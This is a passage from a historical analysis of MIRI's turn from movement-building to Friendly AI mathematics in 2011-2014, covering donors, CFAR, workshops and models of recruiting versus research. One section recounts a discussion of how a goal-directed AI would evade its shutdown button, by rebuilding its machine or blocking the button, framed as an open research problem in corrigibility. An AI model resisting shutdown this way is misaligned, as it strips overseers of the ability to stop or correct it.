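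A handful of comments cannot show that Muehlhauser was wrong. People who discuss a charity's plans in public may be unusually ready to trust it, and a director also hears from donors privately. The ones he heard from might have been richer. In the conversation of May 2011 published by Karnofsky and Tallinn, Tallinn had said that he would rather see tools for controlling AI than more awareness of the danger. In July 2012 he was one of four people matching other donors' gifts, up to a total of $150,000. His opinion could easily have mattered more to Muehlhauser than anything on LessWrong. (Another of the four was Brandon Reinhart, who had gone through the institute's accounts the year before to decide whether it deserved his money.)

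The July drive let supporters earmark gifts for CFAR, and the matching money would follow. MIRI promised to use all other gifts only for "Singularity research and outreach". The CFAR earmark had more force than the restrictions in the 2010 Research Challenge, because CFAR was about to become a separate charity with its own accounts, and the institute would soon be unable to offset an earmark by moving other money. But research and outreach still shared a fund, and the institute was asking for help with the coming Summit as well as the research, so donors still could not earmark a gift for theory alone.

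### CFAR and the Summit leave

Muehlhauser thought creating CFAR was perhaps the most impressive thing the institute did that year, because dozens of small pieces had to work together. By July 2012 CFAR had charitable status and had held retreats in May and June. The May participants rated how glad they were to have come at an average of 9.4 out of 10. By the end of the year CFAR had run five workshops, including one for entrepreneurs and one for mathematically gifted teenagers, and had released an early version of a game that teaches players how confident to be in their beliefs.

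The score of 9.4 measures only how much people enjoyed a retreat. In December 2011 a LessWrong reader, SilasBarta, had complained that the institute kept finding excuses for not publishing statistics on its earlier rationality camps. CFAR took the point more seriously and began a one-year randomised study comparing people who attended the June retreat with a control group, on their reasoning and on various measures of success in life. Yudkowsky had written his essays on rationality on the assumption that good reasoners can be created as well as attracted. The study tested a version of that assumption, using retreats instead of essays.

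The new organisation took staff and time from the institute. Anna Salamon, one of the institute's few research fellows, left to become CFAR's executive director. As recently as July, she had been working on a simple mathematical model of AI risk. Launching CFAR, a movement-building project meant to let the institute stop doing that kind of movement-building, took up a good part of the year before the institute's turn to research and was the main reason it had fallen behind its plan.

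CFAR would go on teaching people to reason, in the same city and for much the same community, so supporters of the institute and CFAR together were still paying for both kinds of work. They could now choose which to fund, and the institute's director no longer had to divide his time. But the separation by itself achieved little for a donor who cared about the overall balance between the two kinds of work.

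The institute gave up the Summit for a different reason. According to MIRI, Singularity University, a separate organisation that taught courses on new technologies, approached the institute in late 2011 with an offer to acquire the conference. The deal closed in December 2012. Muehlhauser credited Michael Vassar, who had built up the event as president, and called the deal the non-profit equivalent of a "successful exit", the start-up term for founders selling their company at a good price. As part of the deal, the institute also agreed to change its name, and it became MIRI in January 2013. Amy Willey, who had organised the last three Summits, moved to Michigan and left the staff.

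The institute put most of the proceeds into a separate fund for Friendly AI researchers. It could not spend that part on daily operations, and said so repeatedly when asking for more donations. Donors sometimes attach similar restrictions to gifts, but the institute had imposed this one on itself. That made it weaker, because a board can usually reverse its own decision but would need a donor's consent to change the purpose of a restricted gift. The fund probably did increase the amount available for research, since the institute had so far spent very little on full-time Friendly AI researchers and had little existing research money to move elsewhere in exchange. Supporters who had heard about the coming research for years could also now see that money had been set aside for it.

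By selling the Summit, the institute gave up a yearly chance to meet potential donors and its only substantial source of income other than donations. The event had brought in close to 30 per cent of the institute's income in 2011, though its expenses used up much of that. The institute's planners had described it that year as a growing source of funds. Without it, the institute would depend more on donors, and would be asking them to pay for work that most of them could not judge.

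### "Well enough"

The institute announced the change of direction in December 2012, in an appeal with a matching fund of $115,000. It said it had "largely focused on movement-building" for twelve years because it needed a community of supporters and a pool of possible researchers. Now that it had both, the institute said, it would spend a much larger share of its funds on research in 2013.

Two versions survive. In the one on MIRI's website, the writer first declares "Mission Accomplished" and then qualifies this to "Mission Accomplished Well Enough to Pivot to Research". The LessWrong version has only the second phrase, and it refers to "qualified researchers" available to hire where the website has "many qualified researchers". The changes may have been routine editing, but a more modest claim was also safer on LessWrong, where people had been asking since 2011 how many researchers the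 movement had produced.

Even the modest version is hard to reconcile with what Muehlhauser had said during the summer. He had told Karnofsky that a Friendly AI team would need at least a few million dollars a year and enough interested people that some would be outstanding mathematicians. The institute had not clearly met either condition. MIRI's newsletter describes 2012 as its most successful year of fundraising yet, without giving a figure, but the institute would have had to raise several times as much as in 2011 to reach a few million dollars. The appeal reported that researchers were available if the institute could afford them, but its plans for the coming months included trying hard to "recruit enough top-level math talent" to launch the team.

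The institute seems to have been starting something smaller than the team Muehlhauser had costed, in the hope that a visible beginning would bring in the rest. It was only promising to set up the infrastructure for a team. It may instead have quietly lowered the bar because the wait for millions of dollars had begun to look endless, but that seems less likely. Starting small was also a sensible way out of an old difficulty. Another year of recruiting before research could always be justified, so somebody had to decide that an imperfect pool of candidates would do.

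Earlier in 2012 the institute had a small success with a week-long workshop on one open problem in Friendly AI. Yudkowsky, Marcello Herreshoff, the computer scientist Paul Christiano and Mihály Bárász took part, and estimated that they had made enough progress for one to three papers, if they wrote it up. Bárász was also one of the eight donors behind the December matching fund. His part in the research put him in a much better position than most donors to judge it, though he was hardly neutral.

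The appeal's twelve years of movement-building are about twice as long as the phase MIRI described in 2024, which it dated to about 2006 to 2012. The 2024 dating fits the events better, because the institute held its first Summit in 2006 and Yudkowsky began his regular essays on rationality later that year. The twelve years may just have been counted from the founding, with the word "largely" allowing for the earlier work. But they make for a simpler story, in which the institute patiently prepared for twelve years and then began object-level work. On the 2024 dating, it tried object-level work first, found that it lacked the people and the money, set out to gather both, and returned to the work in 2013.

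In the discussion under the appeal, Yudkowsky said he thought an additional dollar did more good at CFAR than at the institute. He also said that he knew of no good way to scale up either funding or the number of researchers without producing more rationalists.

The first opinion is compatible with the turn to research. CFAR was new and short of money, while the institute had just set aside the proceeds of a sale, so an extra dollar might well do more good at CFAR even if research mattered more overall. The second is harder to reconcile. If the supply of money and researchers still depended on creating rationalists, the job that the institute's appeal described as done well enough was unfinished, and the institute had passed it to CFAR and needed CFAR to succeed.

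He was also ready to put his own time into it. In an appeal to readers of *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, he explained that the institute paid him and CFAR did not. The institute had allowed him to offer to work on the novel full-time until he finished it, if his readers responded well enough. It was therefore prepared to let its principal theorist write fiction for the benefit of a rationality charity, just as it was announcing that much more of its money would go to research. In August 2011 the planners had expected him to return to Friendly AI once his books were done. By the end of 2012 the books were on hold, and he had published 12 introductory posts on how to reason about knowledge and truth, which were to be followed by the series on open problems.

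One supporter in the discussion knew about this offer and hoped it would succeed, but was still giving only to the institute because the turn to research meant donors could now "supposedly aim the money at FAI". This supporter is the clearest example of a donor who wanted what Muehlhauser said donors wanted, though the word "supposedly" suggests that the supporter would be checking how the money was used.

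### Who wanted the turn

The order of events suggests that management, rather than donors, started the turn to research. In August 2011, staff had planned to separate out rationality training and gave research on Friendly AI as the reason. By that December, Muehlhauser was pressing his colleagues to publish. Singularity University offered to buy the Summit at about the same time, and the sale did not depend on donors demanding it. When Muehlhauser wrote about anxious supporters, CFAR already had its charitable status and Singularity University had been interested in the Summit for more than half a year.

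The managers and the donors were not entirely separate groups, however. The board approved the 2011 plan, and earlier that year three of its five directors had been major recent donors. They could have put any wish for more research directly into the plan instead of writing anxious letters, and it would now be indistinguishable from the staff's own ideas. Tallinn's preference for tools over awareness also predated the plan by three months.

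Muehlhauser's use of the word "fighting" suggests that someone opposed him, though he did not say who. Even a colleague who did not oppose research but wanted to finish the books or run one more Summit first would have been enough to slow him down. A director in such a dispute has a stronger case if he can say that the donors agree with him. Donors may therefore have had their influence by strengthening one side of a disagreement among the staff, even if Muehlhauser somewhat overestimated their impatience.

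Muehlhauser also had a financial reason to hurry. In February 2011 the staff had told GiveWell that they had no immediate plans for more funding, according to the notes hosted by Open Philanthropy. In July 2012 he warned that the institute would not complete its reforms unless fundraising improved within three to six months. By the time of the January newsletter, the December appeal had raised $93,000 of the $115,000 that the matching donors would double, but the institute had already extended the deadline from 5 to 20 January.

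2012 was already a record year for giving, and much of the money must have come in while the institute still owned the Summit. If donors had been holding back until research came first, giving would probably have fallen before the turn and recovered after it. The evidence fits a milder influence better. The managers had chosen the direction before donors became openly impatient, and a buyer made part of it affordable. Donors probably affected how soon the institute committed itself and how boldly it described the change. Once it had told them that the preparation was over, it would find it harder to spend another year on it.

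## 2013 to 2014: research comes first and still serves recruitment

In December 2012 the institute promised donors more research but said little about what kind. Its staff spent dozens of hours planning in the first three months of 2013 and consulted more than 20 outside advisers. That April, MIRI (2013) announced that it would put much less effort into public outreach and concentrate on the mathematics of Friendly AI.

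### Why mathematics

MIRI said it cut outreach because it was unclear whether reaching still more people would do much good, and because universities could do outreach better. Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute had recently stepped up its outreach about AI, and Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk was starting to do the same. MIRI could not match either university's prestige.

The case for mathematics took longer to make, because MIRI was also moving away from most of the research it had been publishing.

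| Kind of research | What it involves | Why MIRI gave it less priority |
|---|---|---|
| Exposition | Writing up clearly what insiders already know | The basics were in print, and Nick Bostrom was writing a book on the subject |
| Strategy | Working out how AI is likely to develop and what would help | Few people can do it well, and academics often ignore it |
| Philosophy of Friendly AI | Questions that nobody can yet state precisely, such as what humanity would want if it knew more | Few people can do it well, and academics are slower to take it up |

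MIRI had an advantage in mathematics because Yudkowsky had done more than anyone to develop the technical side of the theory. Mathematics also attracts academic attention more easily than strategy research. Readers of a strategy paper have to accept several disputed assumptions before they can use it, such as the claim that a highly intelligent machine could have almost any goal. A mathematician can start on a clearly stated problem without believing anything about AI. When MIRI posted a draft of an early result on its blog, the Fields Medalist Timothy Gowers and several other professional mathematicians commented within hours.

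One reader objected that this was a poor reason for choosing mathematics. Academic attention to strategy might be so much more valuable than attention to logic that it would be worth seeking even if it was harder to get. The reader also thought that MIRI could easily buy useful strategy research, because outsiders only needed to improve on what was publicly available. Much of the best thinking was in the heads of Yudkowsky and Carl Shulman, where nobody else could check it. Muehlhauser replied that he had tried many times to get it written down, and that paying the two men more would not make them write faster. He left the value of academic attention to be discussed in person.

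### The workshops

MIRI started with small workshops rather than by hiring mathematicians. It was short of money for salaries and did not know how to produce this kind of research efficiently, which workshops were a cheap way to learn. It expected later workshops in 2013 to have four to eight participants and cost about $5,000 each. Five of them would cost about $25,000, less than Anna Salamon's salary in 2011.

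The model was the week-long workshop of November 2012, where four people had produced a new kind of logic. In 1936 the logician Alfred Tarski had published a proof that a consistent formal language rich enough for arithmetic cannot define which of its own sentences are true. The workshop's logic instead assigns probabilities to sentences, including sentences about those probabilities. It avoids Tarski's result because it can specify its own probabilities to within any margin of error, however small, but not exactly.

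MIRI's *2013 in Review*, a series of posts by Muehlhauser, describes the five workshops that followed.

| Workshop in 2013 | Participants | Length | Subject and outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | 12, of whom 5 stayed throughout | Three weeks | As many open problems as possible, with most progress on three |
| July | 8 | One week | AIs that reason about themselves; slower progress than in April |
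| September | 11 | One week | Decision theory |
| November, at Oxford | 11 | One week | The same subjects as in July |
| December | 13 | One week | The same subjects again; seven short technical reports |

Three of the four later workshops were larger than MIRI had planned, so they may have cost more than $5,000.

Much of the work concerned the Löbian obstacle, named after a theorem that Martin Löb published in 1955. Suppose that an AI rewrites itself only when it can prove that the new version is safe, and that the new version will also act only on proofs. The AI cannot foresee every proof its successor will find, so it has to prove a general rule that whatever the successor proves is true. If both versions use the same axioms, the AI has to prove from those axioms that everything provable from them is true. By Löb's theorem, a system that can prove "if I can prove P, then P is true" can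 already prove P. A system could therefore prove the general rule only if it could prove every statement, including false ones, which would make it useless. An AI of this kind can trust a successor with weaker axioms, but that successor can trust only something weaker still, so each rewrite loses some reasoning power. The researchers wanted to find out how a system could approve changes to itself without this loss.

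MIRI held the workshops to make progress on such problems, introduce more people to them, and find researchers worth hiring. It did best at finding researchers. It received 227 serious applications to attend. By the end of the year, it had judged 60 of the applicants promising and hosted 23 of them at a workshop. MIRI had previously had little or no contact with about half of those 23. Two participants, Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares, became full-time researchers in April 2014. Soares had prepared for his first workshop by working through several textbooks from a reading list on MIRI's website.

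Muehlhauser's impression was that MIRI had published about as much Friendly AI research in 2013 as in all its earlier years combined. He admitted that 2013 was also the first year it had tried to, and that Yudkowsky alone had done far more research between 2000 and 2012, counting his unpublished work.

The 35 people who attended did less work of their own afterwards than Muehlhauser had hoped. Most were under 30 and had published little, and only three held a post of assistant professor or above. The most common complaint he heard from the leading researchers he wanted to attract was that MIRI's work was not formal enough, or took too much effort to understand. MIRI could win attention with mathematics only if it wrote in a way that mathematicians would read. Its paper on the Löbian obstacle and related problems had taken about two months of researchers' time.

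### What the remaining outreach brought in

MIRI still did some outreach in 2013, though it no longer ran the Singularity Summit. Muehlhauser reported on the results in January 2014, in another part of MIRI's *2013 in Review*. He separated direct outreach about superintelligence from indirect outreach through subjects such as rationality and effective altruism, the movement for using evidence to do as much good as possible. Some of his audience figures for direct outreach are guesses from memory.

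| Direct outreach in 2013 | Size | Visible result |
|---|---|---|
| Talks at Stanford, Oxford and three technology companies | About 145 people in all | None so far, beyond keeping in touch with supporters |
| Talks at the Effective Altruism Summit | About 50 people | Some donations |
| A relaunch party and a book launch | About 65 and 75 people, mostly close friends of MIRI | No major press stories, although journalists were invited |
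| Two reviews of James Barrat's book on AI risk | About 8,500 page views for one of them in its first month | At least 80 copies of the book sold |
| New website | 28,613 visitors a month, against 14,843 for the old one | Hard to measure |

Conversations about superintelligence at networking events seemed to have achieved almost nothing. Muehlhauser thought the subject was too far from what most people already believed. People at the Effective Altruism Summit already held views closer to it, which would explain why only the conversations there brought in money.

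Indirect outreach did better. Yudkowsky wrote new chapters of *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, and MIRI gave away more than 2,500 paperback copies of the first 17 chapters. The paperback stops partway through chapter 17, and an unusual number of visitors to the novel's website went straight to that chapter, so Muehlhauser estimated that 100 to 400 people a month were coming to the site to read on. When he noticed someone helping MIRI for the first time, with a donation or some research, he usually asked how they had become involved and traced their involvement back to its start. The novel was now the most common starting point, followed by the Sequences.

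The weakness of this method is that Muehlhauser asked only people who had joined, not readers who enjoyed the novel and did nothing, or those it put off. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100,000 people had read the novel and 20 had gone on to help, while one helper had come from the 145 people at the talks. Muehlhauser would have heard about the novel 20 times as often, yet a person at the talks would have been about 34 times as likely to help as a reader. To compare the two, he would have needed to know how many people each had reached and what each had cost.

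His question also identified where people began, which may not be what persuaded them. Someone who found the novel in 2010 and decided to donate after reading a paper on AI in 2013 would be counted under the novel. The talks were also at a disadvantage because they were only months old, while the novel had been running for almost four years. Muehlhauser was gathering more data, which he expected to change his conclusions slightly, though he acknowledged that it might overturn them.

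These figures do not include the time Yudkowsky spent writing the novel. MIRI paid his salary while he took time off from his other work to write it, and at the end of 2013 he was the only researcher among its five full-time staff. MIRI's most successful outreach therefore took time away from its mathematical research. For 2014, Muehlhauser planned to reduce direct outreach further and give Yudkowsky time to write more chapters.

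### Why research might recruit

In an online discussion later in 2013, Muehlhauser guessed that movement-building and learning were "still the best things to do right now" for reducing the risk from AI. By learning he meant finding out which efforts were worth paying for. This was surprising so soon after the December 2012 appeal. He then asked, on his readers' behalf, why MIRI was spending the year on mathematics.

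He answered that mathematics served both purposes. Very able people found it more attractive than strategy research, and some of them went on to think about strategy once they were involved. Without research on the central problem, many of the best people would "bounce off" the cause because they had nothing to work on. By attempting the research, MIRI would also learn how hard it was and which approaches were promising.

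Muehlhauser said that the first two points were historically true, not just speculation. In another discussion, he gave the example of Paul Christiano, an International Mathematical Olympiad silver medallist who first became interested in a puzzle about using cryptography to confine an AI. Christiano then spent more than 200 hours talking to Shulman, and Muehlhauser now considered him one of the most useful people working on strategy. Soares is another good example. He studied from MIRI's reading list and was running MIRI by June 2015, about two years after it began publishing the list. Shulman's remark in 2011 that interested people had no research programme to join also fits Muehlhauser's account.

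The number of people who had been put off is harder to estimate, because they leave little trace and Muehlhauser did not give a count. Some would presumably have left anyway when they saw what the research was like.

One participant asked Muehlhauser whether he had noticed the "warning sign" of discovering new reasons for something he had already decided to do. He said that he had, but that the new reasons resembled the ones that had originally changed his mind, when he had wanted MIRI to concentrate on strategy research in 2013. The April announcement partly supports his account. In it, MIRI argued that mathematics wins academic attention, but used the argument to explain why it preferred mathematics to strategy research, and did not mention people bouncing off. But MIRI had written the announcement on behalf of several people, and Muehlhauser said that Yudkowsky's reasons probably differed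 somewhat from his own.

A reason given late can still be a good one, but a policy with two purposes is harder to judge. Its supporters can defend theorems that lead nowhere by saying they attracted clever people, or defend weak recruitment by pointing to the theorems. To hold MIRI to its plan, a donor would have needed to know beforehand how much research progress and how much recruitment to expect.

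### Were mathematicians the right recruits?

In October 2013 Muehlhauser and Yudkowsky discussed MIRI's strategy with three sympathetic critics: Holden Karnofsky, Dario Amodei and Jacob Steinhardt, a young machine-learning researcher. In the transcript, Open Philanthropy's *A conversation about MIRI strategy* (2014), Karnofsky suggested that MIRI aimed both to do useful work and to attract the right community. Yudkowsky replied, "I guess so." He wanted a community that would do the research itself, and had little hope of influencing some other AI project decades later by handing it a set of results.

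Yudkowsky valued the Löbian obstacle mainly because he could state it clearly enough for other people to work on, which was extremely hard to do for anything in Friendly AI. He did not think it was a major obstacle to building AI, and said that the eventual theory might avoid it. He also expected the work to teach researchers something about how a system can reason about itself, so attracting them was not its only use. Even so, much of the value of MIRI's best-known research problem depended on other people taking it up.

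Choosing problems this way risks favoring the questions that are easiest to state over those that matter most. Steinhardt was much more excited about how an AI could learn what its makers want, and asked MIRI to work on that. Yudkowsky said he could describe other things that nobody knew how to do even with unlimited computing power, but not as crisply.

One such problem he offered during the meeting was how to design an AI that would let people press its shutdown button. Steinhardt suggested a machine that checks for a signal every thousand steps and stops if it finds one. Yudkowsky objected that this was a fact about the machine and not about the mind running on it, since an AI with a goal would have a reason to build itself a new machine without the button. Steinhardt then proposed an AI that pursues its goal as well as it can while always obeying the signal. Yudkowsky replied that such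 an AI would put its hand in front of the button so that the signal would never come. Although both men knew the field well, it took them a long exchange to agree on what the question was. MIRI took up the problem the following year in a paper called "Corrigibility".

Steinhardt also doubted that mathematicians had the best skills for the job. Karnofsky agreed with him that MIRI should spend more time with people who worked on AI, and less with whichever academics happened to pay attention. Karnofsky thought the problem was too hard for a small team trained by Yudkowsky and needed to become an academic field like string theory. Yudkowsky answered that he would find this more attractive if he could picture how everyone would learn to build a friendly AI without somebody having built an unfriendly one five years earlier. The disagreement puzzled Muehlhauser, who thought that engaging academics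 was a large part of his daily work. He suspected that they differed mainly over which academics to approach and how much of the research was safe to do in public.

Later events favour Karnofsky and Steinhardt on the choice of academics. When Yudkowsky suggested that neural networks had lost out to other methods, Steinhardt told him that they were "the hottest thing around". Yudkowsky meant an older style of network, and he regarded the newer "deep belief networks" as different and easier to understand. But today's leading AI systems are neural networks, built largely by people from machine learning. If MIRI had recruited from that field in 2013, it might have had more influence on them, though it might also have had trouble keeping its recruits, since technology companies would soon be competing for the same people.

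Karnofsky's remaining objection was that it was too early to begin, because the philosophical problems would be much easier to solve with better AI to experiment on. If he was right, a research programme could still attract recruits, but they would spend their first years on work that somebody would later do better. Muehlhauser, by contrast, thought that some of the important questions about AI risk would be answered only by people trying to build a safe system.

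### Leaving the outreach to others

Even if movement-building was still the best thing for the cause, Muehlhauser said, other organisations were already doing it. The Oxford and Cambridge institutes would use their prestige to reach the public and other academics. CFAR, now independent, would help the community grow, as would the Centre for Effective Altruism, an Oxford charity that supports the effective altruism movement. At the October meeting, Yudkowsky described MIRI's tactics as holding research workshops and handing community growth to CFAR as far as possible.

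This offered a way to resolve the old dilemma, because a group of organisations can do both research and recruitment if each takes the work it is relatively best at. The two also complement each other, since one organisation's outreach produces interested people and another's research gives them something to do.

By June 2014 there were signs that this was happening. MIRI's *Our mid-2014 strategic plan* (2014) reports that AI researchers had begun to ask what the technical research agenda was and what they and their students could do. MIRI attributed this interest to the public success of the two university institutes and the new Future of Life Institute, and to conversations at conferences with Stuart Russell, a co-author of the leading AI textbook. These researchers might well have lost interest if nobody had been preparing an agenda. In the second half of the year, Bostrom published *Superintelligence*,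 and Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk warned of the dangers of AI in the press. Public discussion of MIRI's main concern grew greatly while MIRI's own outreach was shrinking.

The division was never strict. MIRI's staff spent over 100 hours commenting on drafts of Bostrom's book. According to MIRI, they also published 16 interviews with experts in 2013, partly to get to know researchers who might one day contribute. The Oxford institute also did some technical research.

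It also left donors with a harder choice. One donor said in 2013 that he was unsure whether to keep giving to MIRI or switch to one of the other organisations, because movement-building might do more good if it made people at Google or the US Department of Defense more careful about safety. Muehlhauser agreed that it was hard to tell which of the four organisations (MIRI, CFAR and the two in Oxford) would do the most with a donation. He now had to choose between movement-building and research less often, but donors had to make that choice themselves with less information than he had.

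The organisations could not split Yudkowsky's work between them. MIRI cited him as the reason for its advantage in mathematics, and only he could finish the novel that brought in so many of its helpers.

### Recruiting researchers in 2014

MIRI learned from its workshops that one event could not serve both research and recruitment well. Newcomers could rarely contribute to new research because they needed better tutorials and more time to think. From 2014, MIRI therefore planned to keep research workshops mainly for people who had long followed its work, and to teach newcomers in other ways. It held only one research workshop that year so that its researchers could write up existing results and its staff could concentrate on recruiting.

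MIRI wrote an overview of its research agenda and a study guide, and paid for independent groups, called MIRIx, to meet and discuss its research problems. It also supported a summer camp for mathematically gifted students. It wanted to publish the Sequences as a book, partly because the people who had contributed most to the research had read them. Like the first-contact stories, this evidence lacks a comparison, since MIRI could not see how well people who had never read the Sequences would have done.

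MIRI's *2014 review* (2015) reports that most of the effort in its research programme that year went into attracting researchers and helping them learn the material. By March 2015, MIRI had four full-time technical researchers, up from one at the start of 2014, and about 85 people had attended a MIRIx workshop. It still released 14 technical papers and reports in 2014, compared with 10 in 2013, when most were very short.

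Donors affected the speed of the work more clearly than its direction. In 2013 Jed McCaleb, a technology entrepreneur who had not given before, donated about $525,000. Muehlhauser said the gift let the research programme advance faster than he had planned. He set a very ambitious fundraising target of $1.7 million for 2014, then decided to spend his time on recruiting instead. MIRI received $1,237,557 in contributions that year, almost twice the 2011 amount, though changes in its work and accounting make the comparison rough. The total was still well short of the few million dollars a year that Muehlhauser had once thought a research team would need.

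The research programme also grew more slowly in 2014 than he had hoped. He blamed this mostly on having too few staff to start new recruiting projects. Early in 2015, MIRI hired a MIRIx participant to help run the groups and another contractor to organise its summer workshops.

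## Models of when to build a movement and when to do the research

MIRI's leaders decided each year how to divide their effort between recruiting and research, mostly by judgment. From 2012 onwards, several writers in or near the effective altruism movement looked for a general rule for dividing it, some using equations. They disagreed because they made different assumptions about how fast a movement can grow, how much time it has, and whether its members can do the research later. A small model helps show how much each assumption matters.

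### A community that can recruit or do research

The model is this reference's own illustration, with invented numbers. A community has size S, which starts at 1. (The 1 can stand for a person or a small team.) The community puts a share m of its effort into recruiting and the rest into research. If everyone recruits, it grows at a rate r, so in general

dS/dt = r m S

Its research output up to a deadline T is

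R = ∫₀ᵀ (1 − m) S dt

The deadline is the arrival of dangerous AI, after which research is too late to help.

When y years remain, a member can spend the next year on research or recruiting. A year of research adds 1 to the output. A year of recruiting brings in r new members who can each do about y years of research, so it adds about ry. Recruiting is better as long as y is greater than 1/r. Earlier on, recruits are worth even more, because they can recruit others before they start research. The comparison is the same for every member, so splitting the effort has no benefit. The best plan is for everyone to recruit until T − 1/r and then do research.

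With r at 0.5 a year and T at 12 years, the switch from recruiting to research comes at year 10. By then the community has grown to about 148, and two years of research at that size produce about 297, compared with 12 for research throughout. Recruiting first has almost no advantage when time is short. With T at 3 years, one year of recruiting followed by two of research produces 3.3, compared with 3 for research throughout.

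### Donors who insist on research

Suppose donors insist that at least 40 per cent of the effort always go to research. (They would have to impose this on the whole budget, since a charity can offset a restricted gift by moving other money.) The community then grows at only 0.3 a year and has 20 members at year 10 instead of 148. Even though everyone turns to research at that point, the research total by year 12 is about 66, less than a quarter of what it would have been without the donors' requirement.

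But the deadline might come at year 6, without warning.

| Plan | Output by year 12 | Output if the deadline comes at year 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Recruit for ten years, then do research | 297 | 0 |
| Research throughout | 12 | 6 |
| At least 40 per cent on research | 66 | 6.7 |
| Recruit for four years, do research for two, then repeat | 124 | 14.8 |

The donors' rule therefore works like insurance against an early deadline. It produces some research instead of none if the deadline comes early, but far less than the first plan if it comes late. If these are the only two possible dates, the rule produces more on average than the first plan only when the early one has a more than about 97 per cent chance. A donor who values every unit of research equally should refuse it. The rule makes more sense for a donor who thinks the first few units matter far more than the last few, perhaps because a handful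 of basic results would let AI developers avoid the worst mistakes.

The fourth plan beats the rule at both dates, but only because whoever drew it up guessed that year 6 was dangerous. If AI had arrived at year 3, that plan would have produced nothing, while the rule would have produced 1.9. Reserving a fixed share for research produces some research whenever AI arrives, which is useful to donors who have no idea when that will be.

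Even a short warning would change the comparison. If the community learned at year 5 that AI would arrive at year 6, the full-time recruiters could all switch to research and produce 12.2, while a community under the donors' rule would reach 9.1. This assumes that recruiters can become useful researchers immediately.

The rule also guards against postponing research indefinitely. Suppose that AI has a constant chance of about 10 per cent of arriving each year. The expected time left is then ten years, so a year of recruiting gains about five years of research and gives up one. Next year the expected time left will still be ten years, and the calculation will give the same result. A community that follows it every year will recruit until AI arrives and never do any research. Donors who insist on some research every year can prevent this without finding a mistake in any single year's reasoning.

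### Changing the assumptions

The model so far assumes that nobody leaves the community, that it grows without limit, that research attracts no new members, and that 148 researchers do 148 times as much research as one. The next table changes these assumptions one at a time, keeping r at 0.5 and the deadline at year 12.

| Assumption | When everyone turns to research | Best plan | Research throughout | Donors' rule |
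|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | Year 10 | 297 | 12 | 66 |
| A tenth of members leave each year | Year 9.8 | 100 | 7 | 26 |
| The community cannot grow beyond 20 | Year 6 | 120 | 12 | 66 |
| A year of research also attracts 0.2 new members | Year 9.4 | 375 | 50 | 158 |
| Four times the researchers do only twice the work | Gradually, by year 10 | 34 | 12 | 24 |

Departures hardly affect when a movement should switch from recruiting to research, but they cut its maximum output by two-thirds. If members left faster than full-time recruiters could replace them, recruiting would never be worthwhile. A limit on growth makes the best time to switch four years earlier, because recruiting is pointless once everyone suitable has joined.

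Crowding does the most to narrow the gap between the donors' rule and the best plan. When extra researchers get in each other's way or repeat each other's work, a huge community at the end is worth much less, and the rule produces only about 30 per cent less than the best plan. With crowding, if AI arrives at year 6, output by then is 6.2 under the rule and 2.2 under the best plan.

Research might also be necessary for recruiting, as Muehlhauser suggested when he said that many of the best people would leave if they had nothing to work on. Suppose that growth is proportional to the share of effort put into recruiting multiplied by the share put into research. A community that puts 70 per cent into recruiting and 30 per cent into research then grows no faster than one that does the reverse, and it produces less research. The best plan therefore never gives research less than half, so requiring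 at least 40 per cent for research would not change it.

### What a recruit is worth

The rate of 0.5 a year is close to a guess in a well-known argument for recruiting. In *The haste consideration*, a post on the blog of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, Wage (2012) asked readers how long they would need to persuade one person to become an effective altruist at least as effective as themselves. He thought most people could do it in under two years.

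Wage then compared two lives. In the first, you do nothing altruistic for two years, then spend the rest of your life doing as much good as you can. In the second, you spend two years finding such a recruit, then never do anything altruistic again. The second life leads to at least as much good, because your recruit does everything you would have done. Two years of recruiting now may therefore be worth as much as all your later work.

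Wage answered the objection that in the first life you could go on to recruit ten people yourself by saying that someone "at least as effective" would by definition do something at least as good. The answer is valid, but it makes the recruit very hard to find. Yudkowsky's recruit would have had to match his work on the theory, his essays and his novel, and would otherwise have to have done no good at all. Few such people existed, and two years was an optimistic estimate for finding one. Wage's argument also has no deadline. In the model, it holds until about two years before AI arrives, after which a recruit who takes two years to find comes too late to do anything.

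Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *How valuable is movement growth?*, valued a recruit differently. He assumed that a movement will eventually stop growing at some size, and that recruiting only gets it there sooner. The benefit is then

(eventual size − current size) × time gained

In his example, a movement of 10,000 people gains 10 a day and will end up with 100,000. Ten extra recruits bring its growth forward by a day. That gives the movement an extra 90,000 person-days of work, about 250 years, so each recruit is worth about 25 years.

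The result depends heavily on the movement's eventual size, which nobody knows. A recruit is worth 2.5 years if the movement will stop at 20,000 people, and 2,500 years if it will reach 10 million. Supporters who disagree about how popular AI safety could become may therefore disagree a thousandfold about the value of a conference, even if they agree on how many people it recruited.

Cotton-Barratt distinguished publicity, which makes more people aware of a movement, from advocacy, which makes people think better of it. He thought advocacy was probably more important when opinion will always be divided. He imagined a movement of 10,000 people that will reach a million, and a stunt that brings in 300 recruits but permanently puts off 1 per cent of those who might have joined. The recruits bring growth forward by a month, which adds about 82,500 years of work. But the movement ends up 10,000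 people smaller, which loses 200,000 years of work over 20 years at full size. The loss is easy to underestimate because 1 per cent of the present membership is only 100 people. The Singularity Institute's old appeal for seed AI programmers may have done similar damage if it put off many machine-learning researchers.

In a foreword added in 2017, Cotton-Barratt said he had left out the cost of coordinating a large movement. People also differ greatly in how much they can contribute to a given problem, so the ideal movement might include as many as possible of those very well placed to help, and few others. For a technical subject like Friendly AI, that could be a small community that reaches its limit early, as in the third row of the table.

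### Research that comes too early

In the model, a year of research is worth the same whenever somebody does it. In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord thought this was badly wrong for dangers decades away. He called the problem nearsightedness. Someone who spends ten years on the safety of self-improving AI might later learn that another danger mattered more, that policy was the better approach, or that mainstream researchers would have done the work anyway. Ord thought it quite plausible that specific research done in 2014 had less than a tenth of the value of the same research done later.

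Other kinds of work are worth more when they come early. Changing direction saves more effort the sooner it happens, and skills are useful for longer if people learn them young. Movement-building can compound, and Ord thought an early hour of it "could very well produce a hundred extra hours" later. Money, supporters and political influence are also less exposed to nearsightedness because people can redirect them when the danger becomes clearer. He advised doing more of this work over the following decade and more object-level research in the decades after that.

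Nearsightedness also weakens the donors' insurance, because research on the wrong problem doesn't protect against an early deadline. If research before year 10 is worth only a tenth as much, the 40 per cent rule produces about 43 by year 12 instead of 66, and if AI arrives at year 6, the rule has produced only 0.7.

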